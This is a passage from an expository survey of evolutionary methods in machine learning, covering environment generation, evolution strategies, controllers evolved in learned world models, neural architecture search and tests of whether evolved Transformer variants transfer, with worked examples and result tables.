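| Test terrain | PLR, share solved | ACCEL, share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 73% |
| Standard "hardcore" course | 21% | 65% |
| Courses in POET's hardest group | 1% | 12% |
| Stairs | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's walkers solved at least 44% of the tests for each obstacle they had trained on, but only 12% of those with stairs, the only obstacle in the table that never appeared in training. As with the Context+Skill networks, variation in familiar features helped much less with an unfamiliar one.

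The comparison with POET again shows the trade-off between generalists and specialists. Parker-Holder and colleagues recreated six of the hardest courses that POET's specialists had solved. Their generalists rarely succeeded, though nine of the ten trained agents solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 tries. The generalists had a harder test because their layout changed on every try, while each of POET's specialists faced a single layout. Training the generalists also took less than 0.5% as many simulated steps as POET used.

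Choosing levels by regret might also reduce goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs to the right-hand end has zero regret when the coin is there. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent misses it and loses all 10 points. If random edits sometimes moved the coin, and the regret estimate reflected the lost points, such levels would stay in the store and the agent would train on them often. The mistake would not show up as regret if the edits never moved the coin.

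### COvolve

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. This is evolutionary search over programs rather than neuroevolution, because no neural network controls the agent. A policy for a maze might be a page of code that plans a route and works out which key to fetch first.

In each round, the language model writes several variants of the latest policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment. It then scores every existing policy in every existing environment. Finally, the language model writes several variants of the newest environment, and COvolve keeps the one in which the existing policies do worst.

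A policy written for the newest environment may fail in older ones. COvolve therefore keeps all the policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that make the worst average result as good as possible:

p* = argmaxₚ minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ · mᵢⱼ

Here mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, and pᵢ is the probability of choosing policy i. Suppose an old policy succeeds 100% of the time in environment 1 and 20% in environment 2, while a new one succeeds 40% and 100% of the time. Using only the new policy gives a worst case of 40%. Choosing the old one with probability 3/7 gives about 66% in both environments. The agent chooses without observing the environment, so mixing policies protects against forgetting but doesn't help the agent recognise which environment it is in.

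Sygkounas and colleagues tested the policies on standard benchmarks that had not appeared during the search. Three were mazes, and the fourth was a new town in the CARLA driving simulator. The average scores, out of 1, were:

| Benchmark | Latest policy only | All policies, equal chances | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
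| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| New town in CARLA | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The mazes can't show whether the mixture helps, because the latest policy alone was also perfect. They were considerably simpler than the mazes COvolve had generated, with at most one locked door and one key. In the new town the mixture did better by 0.09 on average, but two runs of the search are too few to be confident of that difference, given standard deviations of 0.05 for the mixture and 0.09 for the latest policy.

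The benchmarks were new to the search, but they are also public, so GPT-5.2's training data may have included them or code that solves them. If so, a high score could partly reflect what the language model had already learned about such mazes.

The gradual sequence of environments seemed to matter. When the researchers asked the language model for a policy for the hardest environment straight away, it failed in all three domains, even with repeated revisions. Direct training had failed similarly on POET's hardest courses, though it searched over a network's weights.

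## Evolution strategies and deep networks, 2017 to 2021

POET improved its walkers with the kind of evolution strategy (ES) that researchers at OpenAI had scaled up in 2017. Until then, most evolved networks had been orders of magnitude smaller than deep learning networks. HyperNEAT could set more than 100,000 weights, but its networks had few layers. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a belief, seldom written down, that evolution suited small networks while deep learning had moved on to larger and deeper ones. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) undermined that belief by training deep networks using only random changes to their weights and the total score each changed network earned.

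### The ES update

The single network that ES maintains has weights θ, and each of its noisy copies has weights θ + σε. Here ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise scale σ sets how far the copies stray from θ. If F(w) is the fitness of a network with weights w, ES tries to maximise the average fitness of the copies:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

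E is the average over all possible noise, and researchers call J a smoothed objective. F can change abruptly when a tiny change in one weight makes a walker trip, but the average over many nearby networks changes gradually, so J has a gradient even where F has none.

To find that gradient, write the average as an integral over all networks w, each weighted by the probability density p(w) that a copy lands there:

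J(θ) = ∫ F(w) p(w) dw, with p(w) proportional to exp(−|w − θ|² / 2σ²)

Moving θ does not affect the fitness of any particular network w. It only changes how likely the noise is to produce that network. The derivative of p(w) with respect to θ is p(w) · (w − θ)/σ², and because w − θ = σε, this equals p(w) · ε/σ. The gradient is therefore

∇J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) · ε] / σ

or the average of fitness times noise, divided by the noise scale. The derivative of F appears nowhere in it, so the simulator and the network can both contain abrupt steps. In practice the algorithm estimates the average from n copies and moves θ in that direction, with α setting the size of the step:

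θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Take an invented network with two weights, θ = (1, 0.5), and let σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Four copies get these scores:

| Copy | Noise ε | Weights | Fitness | Fitness × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1.1, 0.55) | 12 | (12, 6) |
| 2 | (−1, −0.5) | (0.9, 0.45) | 8 | (−8, −4) |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | (1.05, 0.4) | 9 | (4.5, −9) |
| 4 | (−0.5, 1) | (0.95, 0.6) | 11 | (−5.5, 11) |

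The last column adds up to (3, 4). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives an estimated gradient of (7.5, 10), and multiplying by α gives a step of (0.075, 0.1). The new weights are (1.075, 0.6). A genetic algorithm would have kept copy 1, the fittest, but ES discards all four copies and moves to a point that none of them occupied.

The copies in this example come in mirrored pairs, with the noise in one the exact opposite of the noise in the other. Adding 100 to every score would therefore leave the estimate unchanged, because the extra terms cancel. Salimans and colleagues also used mirrored pairs, to reduce the variance of the estimate. They replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one copy with an unusually high score could not dominate the step.

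### Shared random seeds

A good estimate for a deep network takes thousands of copies per step, so ES needs many machines. When gradient-based methods are spread over several machines, each machine has to send the others a whole gradient, with one number per weight, but Salimans and colleagues reduced the message to a single number for ES.

Their method relies on the fact that a short number called a seed determines the whole sequence of a computer's random numbers. A machine that has every other machine's seed can recreate all the noise, so it needs only the fitness that each copy achieved. Each machine therefore sends out one score, receives the others' scores, and calculates the same update. For a network with 167,000 weights, each message contains one number instead of 167,000.

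Recreating the noise took only a small fraction of the time, even with 1,440 processor cores. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 80 such machines.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Salimans and colleagues compared ES with TRPO, a gradient-based RL algorithm, on simulated robots, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons for both. On all six tasks they list, ES reached the score TRPO had achieved after five million simulated steps. It needed 7.9 times as many steps as TRPO for a two-legged walker and 6.9 times as many for a one-legged hopper, but only 0.3 times as many for a swimmer. On the humanoid, ES also found gaits that TRPO never did, such as walking sideways or backwards.

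They then trained convolutional networks, which process images, to play 51 Atari games from the pixels on the screen. ES scored higher than A3C, a leading RL algorithm of the time, in 23 games and lower in 28. ES used a billion frames per game and A3C used 320 million, but the amount of computation was about the same because ES needs no backpropagation. Training on each game took about an hour with 720 cores.

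ES can compete with RL partly because long episodes do not make its gradient estimate noisier. It chooses random weights once per episode, however long the episode lasts. RL methods such as TRPO choose random actions at every step, so the noise in their estimate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode, unless they discount distant rewards or predict them.

Salimans and colleagues argue that the number of steps ES needs depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the number of weights, although in theory it can grow in proportion to the number of weights. Duplicating every input to a simple model, for example, doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones. A more serious obstacle was that noisy copies of the Atari networks often took the same action whatever was on the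 screen. To fix this, the researchers had to rescale the signals inside each network, using a fixed set of reference images.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

ES follows an estimated gradient, so its success did not show whether evolution could train deep networks without one. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a simple genetic algorithm, without crossover, on networks that played Atari games and had more than four million weights. Each generation had about 1,000 networks. The best 20 became parents, and each child was a copy of one parent with a little noise added to every weight. The best network of each generation passed unchanged into the next.

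Storing 1,000 of these networks takes a lot of memory, so Such and colleagues used seeds too. They recorded each network as the seed for its initial weights followed by the seed for every mutation in its ancestry. A computer can rebuild all four million weights from this list, which took up only thousands of bytes, at least 8,000 times less than the weights.

They tested the algorithm on 13 games, against ES, A3C and DQN, the RL algorithm that had first made deep networks famous for playing Atari. They also tried random search, which generates networks without any selection and keeps the best. These are the scores for five of the games:

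| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

A3C scored best in four of the 13 games, and the other three trained methods scored best in three each. DQN used 200 million frames per game, a fifth as many as the genetic algorithm, though it took seven to ten days to process them. The genetic algorithm did much worse on the humanoid, where it took about 15 times as long as ES to reach a slightly worse result.

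Random search beat DQN in three games and A3C in six, which suggests that some of these games were easier than they were thought to be. In Frostbite, one randomly generated network jumped between moving icebergs, built an igloo and went inside, scoring 3,620. When Such and colleagues ran the network from 200 other starts, its median score was 3,170.

Those starts differed only in how long the game idled before the network took control, up to 30 steps. Most of the Atari scores for ES and the genetic algorithm come from this same mild test. Such and colleagues point out that starting from positions human players have reached is a better test of generalisation, but they had no database of those positions. A3C's published scores come from human starts, so the comparisons with A3C may favour both evolutionary methods. The 2017 results are good evidence that selection can train large networks,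 but little evidence of how those networks perform in a changed game.

### Robustness to changed weights

There is still reason to expect ES to behave differently, because it maximises the average fitness of a neighbourhood of networks. For example, a single weight might have two good settings. At the first, fitness is 10 but drops to zero if the weight moves by more than 0.01. At the second, fitness is 8 and stays there unless the weight moves by more than 0.1. With noise of σ = 0.02, only 38% of the copies around the first setting stay within its narrow range, so their average fitness is 3.8, while the average around the second is 8. ES therefore favours the second setting, even though the network at the first is fitter. With σ = 0.002, nearly all copies stay in range at both settings, so ES favours the first.

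Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, showed this effect in simple landscapes with two weights. When the path to higher fitness gradually narrowed, ES with large noise stopped partway because too many copies fell off the sides. In a ring-shaped landscape, it settled in the central hole. The copies landed on the ring and scored well, but the network at the centre, the one a user would normally keep, had the lowest fitness. Large noise also let ES cross gaps where fitness was zero, since some copies landed on the far side.

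*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, with enough copies, the ES update approaches an ordinary estimate of the gradient based on differences in fitness. The proof gives both methods the same noise, so it does not imply that ES with large noise follows the slope at a single point.

Lehman and colleagues tested robustness in a deep network using ten humanoid walkers each from ES, TRPO and the genetic algorithm. All the walkers had about 167,000 weights and had reached a reward of about 6,000. The researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of each walker, ran each copy 100 times, and measured robustness as the median reward of the copies divided by the reward of the original.

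The ES walkers kept significantly more of their reward than the others (p < 0.01). Lehman and colleagues call the difference "stark", though they plotted the distributions without listing the ratios. Uber, whose AI lab ran the study, describes the gaits of the perturbed TRPO walkers as significantly less stable. The genetic algorithm's walkers were the most fragile, even when the researchers perturbed them only with the noise the algorithm used for mutation, which was about a ninth as strong. A genetic algorithm selects a network on that network's own score, so it can keep one even if most of its mutated copies would fall over.

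The test suited ES because it used the same noise that ES had trained with (σ = 0.02), whereas TRPO never perturbs weights. This kind of robustness can also hinder training. Such and colleagues tested ES on a maze with a narrow corridor, and it got stuck near the corridor in eight of ten runs. They think too many of the noisy copies hit the walls, which kept the average low even when the best copies got further.

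A network that is robust to changes in its weights may not be robust to changes in its environment. Suppose one of a robot's sensors reads zero throughout training. The network always multiplies that sensor's weights by zero, so noise in them has no effect. If the sensor later starts to read 1, those weights will affect every action, even though selection has never acted on them.

Lehman and colleagues leave open whether networks that tolerate weight noise also tolerate noise in the environment. Some evidence suggests a limited connection between tolerating weight noise and tolerating noise in an agent's actions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof by Lee and Yoon that a policy whose reward is flat around its weights also tolerates small changes to its actions. The proof assumes that everything varies smoothly,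 and it covers only action changes no larger than those the weight noise could cause.

*Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) looked at action noise during training. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, OpenAI's ES produced policies that tolerated it, and on some tasks they scored better than policies trained without noise. When the standard deviation was close to 1, the level at which PPO starts, ES did significantly worse on every task.

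### Controllers evolved inside a learned model

A changed environment may look almost the same but follow different rules. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) evolved a controller inside a neural network's imitation of a video game and then tested it in the game itself. This recreates the reality gap, with the learned model as the simulator and the game as the real world.

Their agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each game frame into a short list of numbers. A memory network predicts the next list from the current one and the agent's action. Gradient descent trained both networks on 10,000 episodes of random play. The third part, the controller, turns the compressed frame and the memory network's internal state into an action. It is a single layer with about 1,000 weights, few enough to evolve with CMA-ES, which Igel had used for pole balancing.

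Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains how CMA-ES adapts its noise. OpenAI's ES adds noise of the same fixed strength to every weight, whereas CMA-ES draws each generation from a cloud whose centre, shape and size all change. The centre moves to a weighted average of the better copies, often the best half. A covariance matrix, which records how the weights vary together, stretches the cloud along directions that have recently worked well. The cloud grows if the centre keeps moving the same way and shrinks if successive moves cancel out. The method uses only the ranking of the scores. The matrix has a separate entry for every pair of weights, or about 376,000 entries for a controller with 867 weights. A network with four million weights would require eight trillion, so CMA-ES is practical only for small networks.

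Ha and Schmidhuber evolved the controller for a car-racing game in the real game. It averaged 906 points, above the 900 required, which was the first reported solution of the task. For the second game, Doom's Take Cover, they evolved the controller entirely inside the memory network. The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the game.

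Early controllers exploited flaws in the model. Some moved in ways that kept the imitation monsters from firing, and others made fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller could read the memory network's whole internal state, which is like playing a game with access to the computer's memory. The model was also least accurate in situations that random play had seldom reached, so a controller could gain by reaching them.

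The remedy was noise. The memory network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from that range. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested each for 100 episodes in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
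| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The controller's fitness in the model was nearly perfect, but it did no better in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. At 1.15 the model was harder than the game. Fireballs moved unpredictably, the player sometimes died for no visible reason, and the controller did better in the game than in the model. Adding still more noise lowered the score in the real game again. Jakobi and his co-authors had found the same pattern with the Khepera robot in 1995, when doubling the simulated noise made transfer worse.

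Fitness in the model fell with every increase in temperature, so only testing in the real game (right-hand column) could show that 1.15 was the best temperature. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes a method that trains controllers entirely inside the learned model. It randomly switches off parts of the model at every step, so that controllers face an enormous number of slightly different worlds. CMA-ES evolves the controllers for 2,000 generations, and only the one with the best average score across those worlds is then run in the real game.

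Noise makes the model's errors harder to exploit but does not correct them. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed letting the controller play the real game, retraining the model on what happened, and repeating. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the later Dreamer systems train the vision and memory parts together.

### Attention agents on altered screens

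The same racing and Doom games later became a test of changed observations. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, evolved an agent that ignores most of the screen. It cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels and calculates how strongly each patch "votes" for every other:

A = softmax(XW_k (XW_q)ᵀ / √147)

X lists the 147 colour values of each patch, and W_k and W_q are small tables of evolved weights. Softmax scales each row of A so that the votes a patch casts add up to 1. The sum of each column is the total vote a patch received. The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes and passes only their positions, not the colours or shapes inside them, to a small recurrent network, which chooses the action.

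The agent has only 3,667 weights, so Tang and colleagues could evolve it with CMA-ES. Backpropagation would have been hard to apply to the step that keeps ten patches and drops the rest. The researchers regard the design as indirect encoding, because about 1,200 evolved numbers produce a table with nearly 280,000 entries.

They then altered the games without further training. In the racing game they changed the colours of the road and grass, put black bars at the sides of the screen, or added a red blob to the background. These were the average scores over 100 episodes:

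| Agent | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model with CMA-ES controller | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Network evolved by a genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| Network trained by PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Attention agent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

Each Doom test had higher walls, a different floor or floating text. The world-model agent's score fell from 959 to between 218 and 243, about as good as random moves. The attention agent's score fell from 1,125 to 934 with higher walls, and stayed above 1,000 with the other two changes.

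The controller's input mattered more to these differences than its training method. Evolution does not explain them, because CMA-ES set the weights of both the attention agent and the world-model controller, which had the best and worst scores with black bars. The genetic algorithm and PPO, which train differently, got similar results, each doing better on some changes and worse on others. The world model's vision network had learnt to reconstruct whole frames, so its summary described the bars as well as the road and gave misleading input to a controller trained without bars. The attention agent discarded the bars. Evolution contributed by making this agent easy to train despite its abrupt selection step.

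Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suited an agent of this kind, because none altered the objects it needed to see. When they added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake one, which resembles goal misgeneralisation.

The agent also failed when the background changed drastically. When YouTube videos replaced the grass, it stopped at one point with its attention on a cat. With random noise as the background, its average score was −58. An agent evolved from scratch with that background reached only 577, and all ten of its patches fell on the noise. Agents that kept 20 patches reached 660, apparently by steering away from the noise without attending to the road.

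## Evolving architectures and whether they transfer, 2017 to 2026

The attention agent coped with altered screens because of its architecture, which Tang and colleagues had designed by hand. Architecture search automates this kind of design. In most work since 2017, an evolutionary algorithm or another search method proposes architectures, and gradient descent trains the weights of each one.

Evolved walkers and pole balancers kept their weights when conditions changed. An evolved architecture usually moves to a new task without its weights, and gradient descent retrains it on the new data. Transfer therefore means that the architecture still beats others after retraining on another dataset, at a larger size or in someone else's code.

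### Regularised evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved networks that classify photographs. They used the existing NASNet search space, where every network is a stack of small modules called cells. "Normal" cells keep the image the same size and "reduction" cells shrink it. All cells of one type are identical, so the researchers had to evolve only two.

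A cell starts with the outputs of the two cells before it. Each of its five steps takes two of the results available so far, applies an operation to each and adds the outputs to make a new result. The cell then joins any unused results to form its output. The eight possible operations include several convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), two kinds of pooling (which summarise each patch by its average or maximum) and doing nothing. This gives about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to specify the two kinds of cell, though many are equivalent.

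The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create 100 random architectures and train each one for 25 passes through the training images. Its fitness is its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training.
2. Draw 25 architectures at random from the population. The fittest of them becomes the parent. This is the tournament.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change, either swapping an operation for another or connecting it to a different earlier result. (In a small share of cases, leave the copy unchanged.)
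4. Train the child from scratch, record its fitness and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest architecture, however fit it is, and return to step 2.

The search ends after 20,000 architectures. Standard tournament selection differs in step 5, where it removes the least fit member of the sample.

Removing the oldest architecture matters because training is noisy. Suppose architecture A would average 90% accuracy over many training runs but happened to score 92%, while B averages 91% and scored 91%. If the search removes only low-scoring architectures, A can survive throughout and beat B whenever they are in the same tournament. Under regularised evolution, A is removed after 100 rounds. Until then it enters about 22% of the tournaments, so even if it wins them all it will have only about 22 children. Those children are trained from scratch, and the ones that closely resemble A will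 mostly score around 90%, so a design can last only if it keeps scoring well when retrained.

Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. Removing the oldest candidate gave significantly better results in four of five small-scale comparisons, which used different datasets and search spaces. They also tried both methods on a toy problem with no networks, in which the fitness of a string of 0s and 1s was its share of 0s plus random noise. Removing the oldest did no worse on short strings and better on long ones. This supports the idea that it helps against noise, although other factors could also contribute in real networks.

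### From small images to large ones

The search used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and still took 450 graphics processors (GPUs) about a week. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best architecture, AmoebaNet-A, by adding cells and filters, and trained it from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Architecture | Designed by | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
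|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | Hand | 79.5 | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 82.7% |
| PNASNet-5 | Another automated search | 86.1 | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 86.7 | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged further | Evolution | 469 | 83.9% |

AmoebaNet-A was the first evolved classifier to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, and its largest version set a record. The search never used ImageNet, so it could not have overfitted to that dataset. This is good evidence that a cell chosen on small images can also work on large ones.

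The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for evolution in particular, because reinforcement learning and another automated method found cells that transferred just as well. When Real and colleagues compared evolution with reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10, evolution improved faster at first, but both ended with similar accuracy, ahead of random search. Their ImageNet comparison includes no randomly chosen cell, so it can't show how much of the 82.8% accuracy came from the search.

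### How well random search does

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) argued that researchers had been comparing their methods with very weak versions of random search. One earlier baseline had used only 24 random architectures. They gave random search the same search space as DARTS, a leading method that searches by gradient descent, and about as much computation.

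They made random search cheaper in two ways. With early stopping, every architecture gets a little training and only the most promising quarter go on to each longer round. With weight sharing, one set of weights serves all the architectures, so a new candidate can be scored without training it separately. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Search method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Average test error |
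|---|---|---|
| Random, 24 architectures | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random, with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random, with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |

The best of 24 random architectures was within about half a percentage point of DARTS, so most of the accuracy came from the search space and the training procedure, which were the same for both. Random search with weight sharing closed most of the remaining gap. Its best run reached 2.85%, and even its average over six runs, 2.92%, closed nearly three quarters of the gap.

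These experiments don't show that regularised evolution was useless, because they used a different search space from Real and colleagues, and another evolved network, AmoebaNet-B, had a lower error of 2.55%. However, finding AmoebaNet-B took about 3,150 GPU-days, over 300 times as many as the DARTS rerun.

Li and Talwalkar also found that short training runs could rank architectures badly. They trained the best architecture from each of four DARTS searches for longer, and the one that performed best after 100 passes through the data came last after 600. A search that relies on short runs may therefore select architectures that learn quickly at the start.

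### Networks that work without trained weights

If gradient descent trains every candidate network, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the structure. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched without training the candidates. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and looked for structures that worked whatever that weight was.

The search starts with networks that have few connections and no hidden neurons. As in NEAT, mutations add a neuron or a connection, and they can also change the curve that a neuron applies to its input. Each network performs the task with the shared weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 in turn. Selection usually favours a high average score and few connections. In a fifth of cases it instead favours a high average and a high best score, so that a larger change can survive before it improves the score.

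Gaier and Ha compared the evolved structures with conventional hand-designed networks on three control tasks. In the first, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The other two are the two-legged walker and the car-racing game. These are average scores over 100 trials:

| Task and network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
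|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up, evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Swing-up, conventional | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walker, evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walker, conventional | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Racing, evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Racing, conventional | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

With the best shared weight, the evolved walker had an effective but inefficient gait, and the car drove well enough but cut corners. The conventional networks could do almost nothing until their weights were trained. After training, the evolved and conventional networks scored about the same.

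The swing-up network shows how a network's structure can determine its behaviour. Three neurons that reverse the sign of their input connect the cart's position to the output, so the network pushes the cart towards the centre. The size of the shared weight changes how hard it pushes but not the direction. Giving each connection its own random weight breaks such relationships, because some connections get the opposite sign from others, and the evolved networks then fail.

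How well the networks tolerated different weights depended on the range used in the search. When Gaier and Ha evolved networks with the weight fixed at a single value, such as 0.7, the search was faster and the final score higher, but changing the weight to 0.6 made the network fail completely. Networks evolved with six different values also worked at values not used in the search. As in experiments that varied bodies or terrain, evolution produced tolerance to the thing that varied, which here was the weight. The test terrains and tracks came from the usual generators, so the results do not show that these networks cope better with a changed environment.

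Gaier and Ha also evolved a network to recognise handwritten digits. It got 82.0% right on average with a random shared weight, 91.9% with the best shared weight and 94.2% after training. A conventional image-processing network gets 99.3%. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) instead evolved the neurons of a fully connected network and left the weights random. Its results suggest that evolving the neurons may be easier than evolving the structure from scratch.

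### The Evolved Transformer in other code

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind most language models. Its central operation, attention, lets the network combine information from different words in a text. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes an attempt to improve the Transformer with an evolutionary search on English-to-German translation.

In The Evolved Transformer (2019), So, Liang and Le used a search space of about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ possible models, so they put the original Transformer in the starting population to give evolution a good parent. They used tournament selection but removed the least fit model in a sample instead of the oldest. They had hoped to save computation by searching on a smaller task, as Real and colleagues had done with CIFAR-10, but a model's performance with less data or shorter training didn't predict its performance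 on the full task well enough.

So and colleagues therefore searched on the full task and saved computation by giving weak candidates less training. At first, every model trains for a fixed number of steps. After evaluating a certain number of models, the algorithm sets a hurdle at the population's average fitness, and new models train for longer only if they clear it. It later adds higher hurdles, and models that clear those train for longer still.

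The resulting architecture beat the Transformer on translation from English into German, French and Czech, and on predicting English text. Its large version set a record for English to German of 29.8 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. A smaller version matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters, and a version with 7 million parameters beat the Transformer by 0.7 BLEU.

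Two years later, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt it in different code, along with dozens of other modified Transformers. They gave each model roughly the same number of parameters or operations as a baseline Transformer with 223 million parameters, and kept the training settings fixed. For the Evolved Transformer they got these results:

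| Test | Baseline Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 71.66 | 73.67 |
| Summarising articles (XSum) | 17.78 | 10.76 |
| Answering questions (WebQuestions) | 23.02 | 24.07 |
| English-to-German translation (BLEU) | 26.62 | 26.58 |

The Evolved Transformer did better on two tests and much worse on summarising. Its advantage disappeared on English-to-German translation, the task it had evolved for. It also ran about 12% fewer training steps per second.

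The test by Narang and colleagues was stricter than the original ones, which all used the same code library as the search. But it was not an exact replication, because the baseline included later improvements to the Transformer and the models were a different size from the 7-million-parameter ones. It also used shared settings, although So and colleagues had found that their architecture trained best with its own schedule for reducing the size of the training steps.

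Most of the human-designed modifications also failed to help, so the problem is not specific to evolution. The ones that helped were mostly small, added parameters or computation, or were first developed in the same code that Narang and colleagues used. They asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check their code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They conjecture that whether a change to the Transformer helps may depend heavily on how it is implemented.

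*Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) reports that random search in a smaller, carefully designed space found a model that beat the Evolved Transformer. This was another sign that the search space mattered more than the search method.

### Sorting useful changes from accidental ones

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) evolved the Transformer again, this time as a program made of basic operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. Random search was impractical in this space. Of the random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% could not train for more than five minutes before becoming numerically unstable. The evolutionary search again started from copies of the Transformer and tested about 25,000 programs, selecting those that predicted text best after a fixed amount of computation.

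The winning program combined good ideas, neutral changes and changes that suited only the search. It multiplied some values by −1.12, which made no difference. One change helped only with texts of a fixed length, and another helped greatly in models of about 35 million parameters, the size used in the search, but less in larger ones. Sharing some weights within the attention mechanism generally made performance worse.

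The researchers removed the changes one at a time in two code libraries and found two changes that reliably helped. One squares the output of ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The other adds a small convolution inside attention, so that each position also draws directly on the positions just before it.

Primer's developers then tested it in three code libraries and at up to 1.9 billion parameters, over 50 times the size used in the search. It matched the quality of a standard model with about a quarter of the computation at 500 million parameters and a third at 1.9 billion. This is much better evidence of transfer than the Evolved Transformer had, though it still came from the team that developed Primer.

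An independent test of squared ReLU, but not of Primer's convolutions, gave a less impressive result. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 newer modifications with a standard baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. Squared ReLU raised average accuracy on 12 language tests from 48.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In models with 3 billion parameters it was ahead by 0.9 points, based on one run of each. The baseline already used a better function than plain ReLU, and the study measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training, not the computation saved.

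Only two of the 19 modifications gave a significant improvement at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those did not train stably at 3 billion. Seven promising ones did train at the larger size and still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed a lot. The best of the seven at the smaller size came sixth at the larger one. If this is typical, a search on small models can find changes that help but can't reliably pick the best one for a large model.

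Zhao and colleagues also found that loss, which architecture searches often use as fitness, can be misleading. Replacing the usual attention function with a sigmoid raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. A search that selected on loss alone would have rated this architecture nearly as good as the baseline.

### Language models that propose the mutations

A mutation in regularised evolution picks at random from a short list of changes. A language model can instead read the program that defines a network and rewrite any part of it. *GraphIR* (2026) describes the step in a formula, which in simplified notation is:

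child ~ π(· | parent, H)

Here π is the language model's probability distribution over possible programs, H is the feedback from earlier evaluations, and ~ means that the child is drawn from π. The algorithm then trains and scores the child and adds it to an archive of possible parents, so selection works much as before. The mutations are no longer blind, because the language model was trained on human designs and can use feedback about what has failed.

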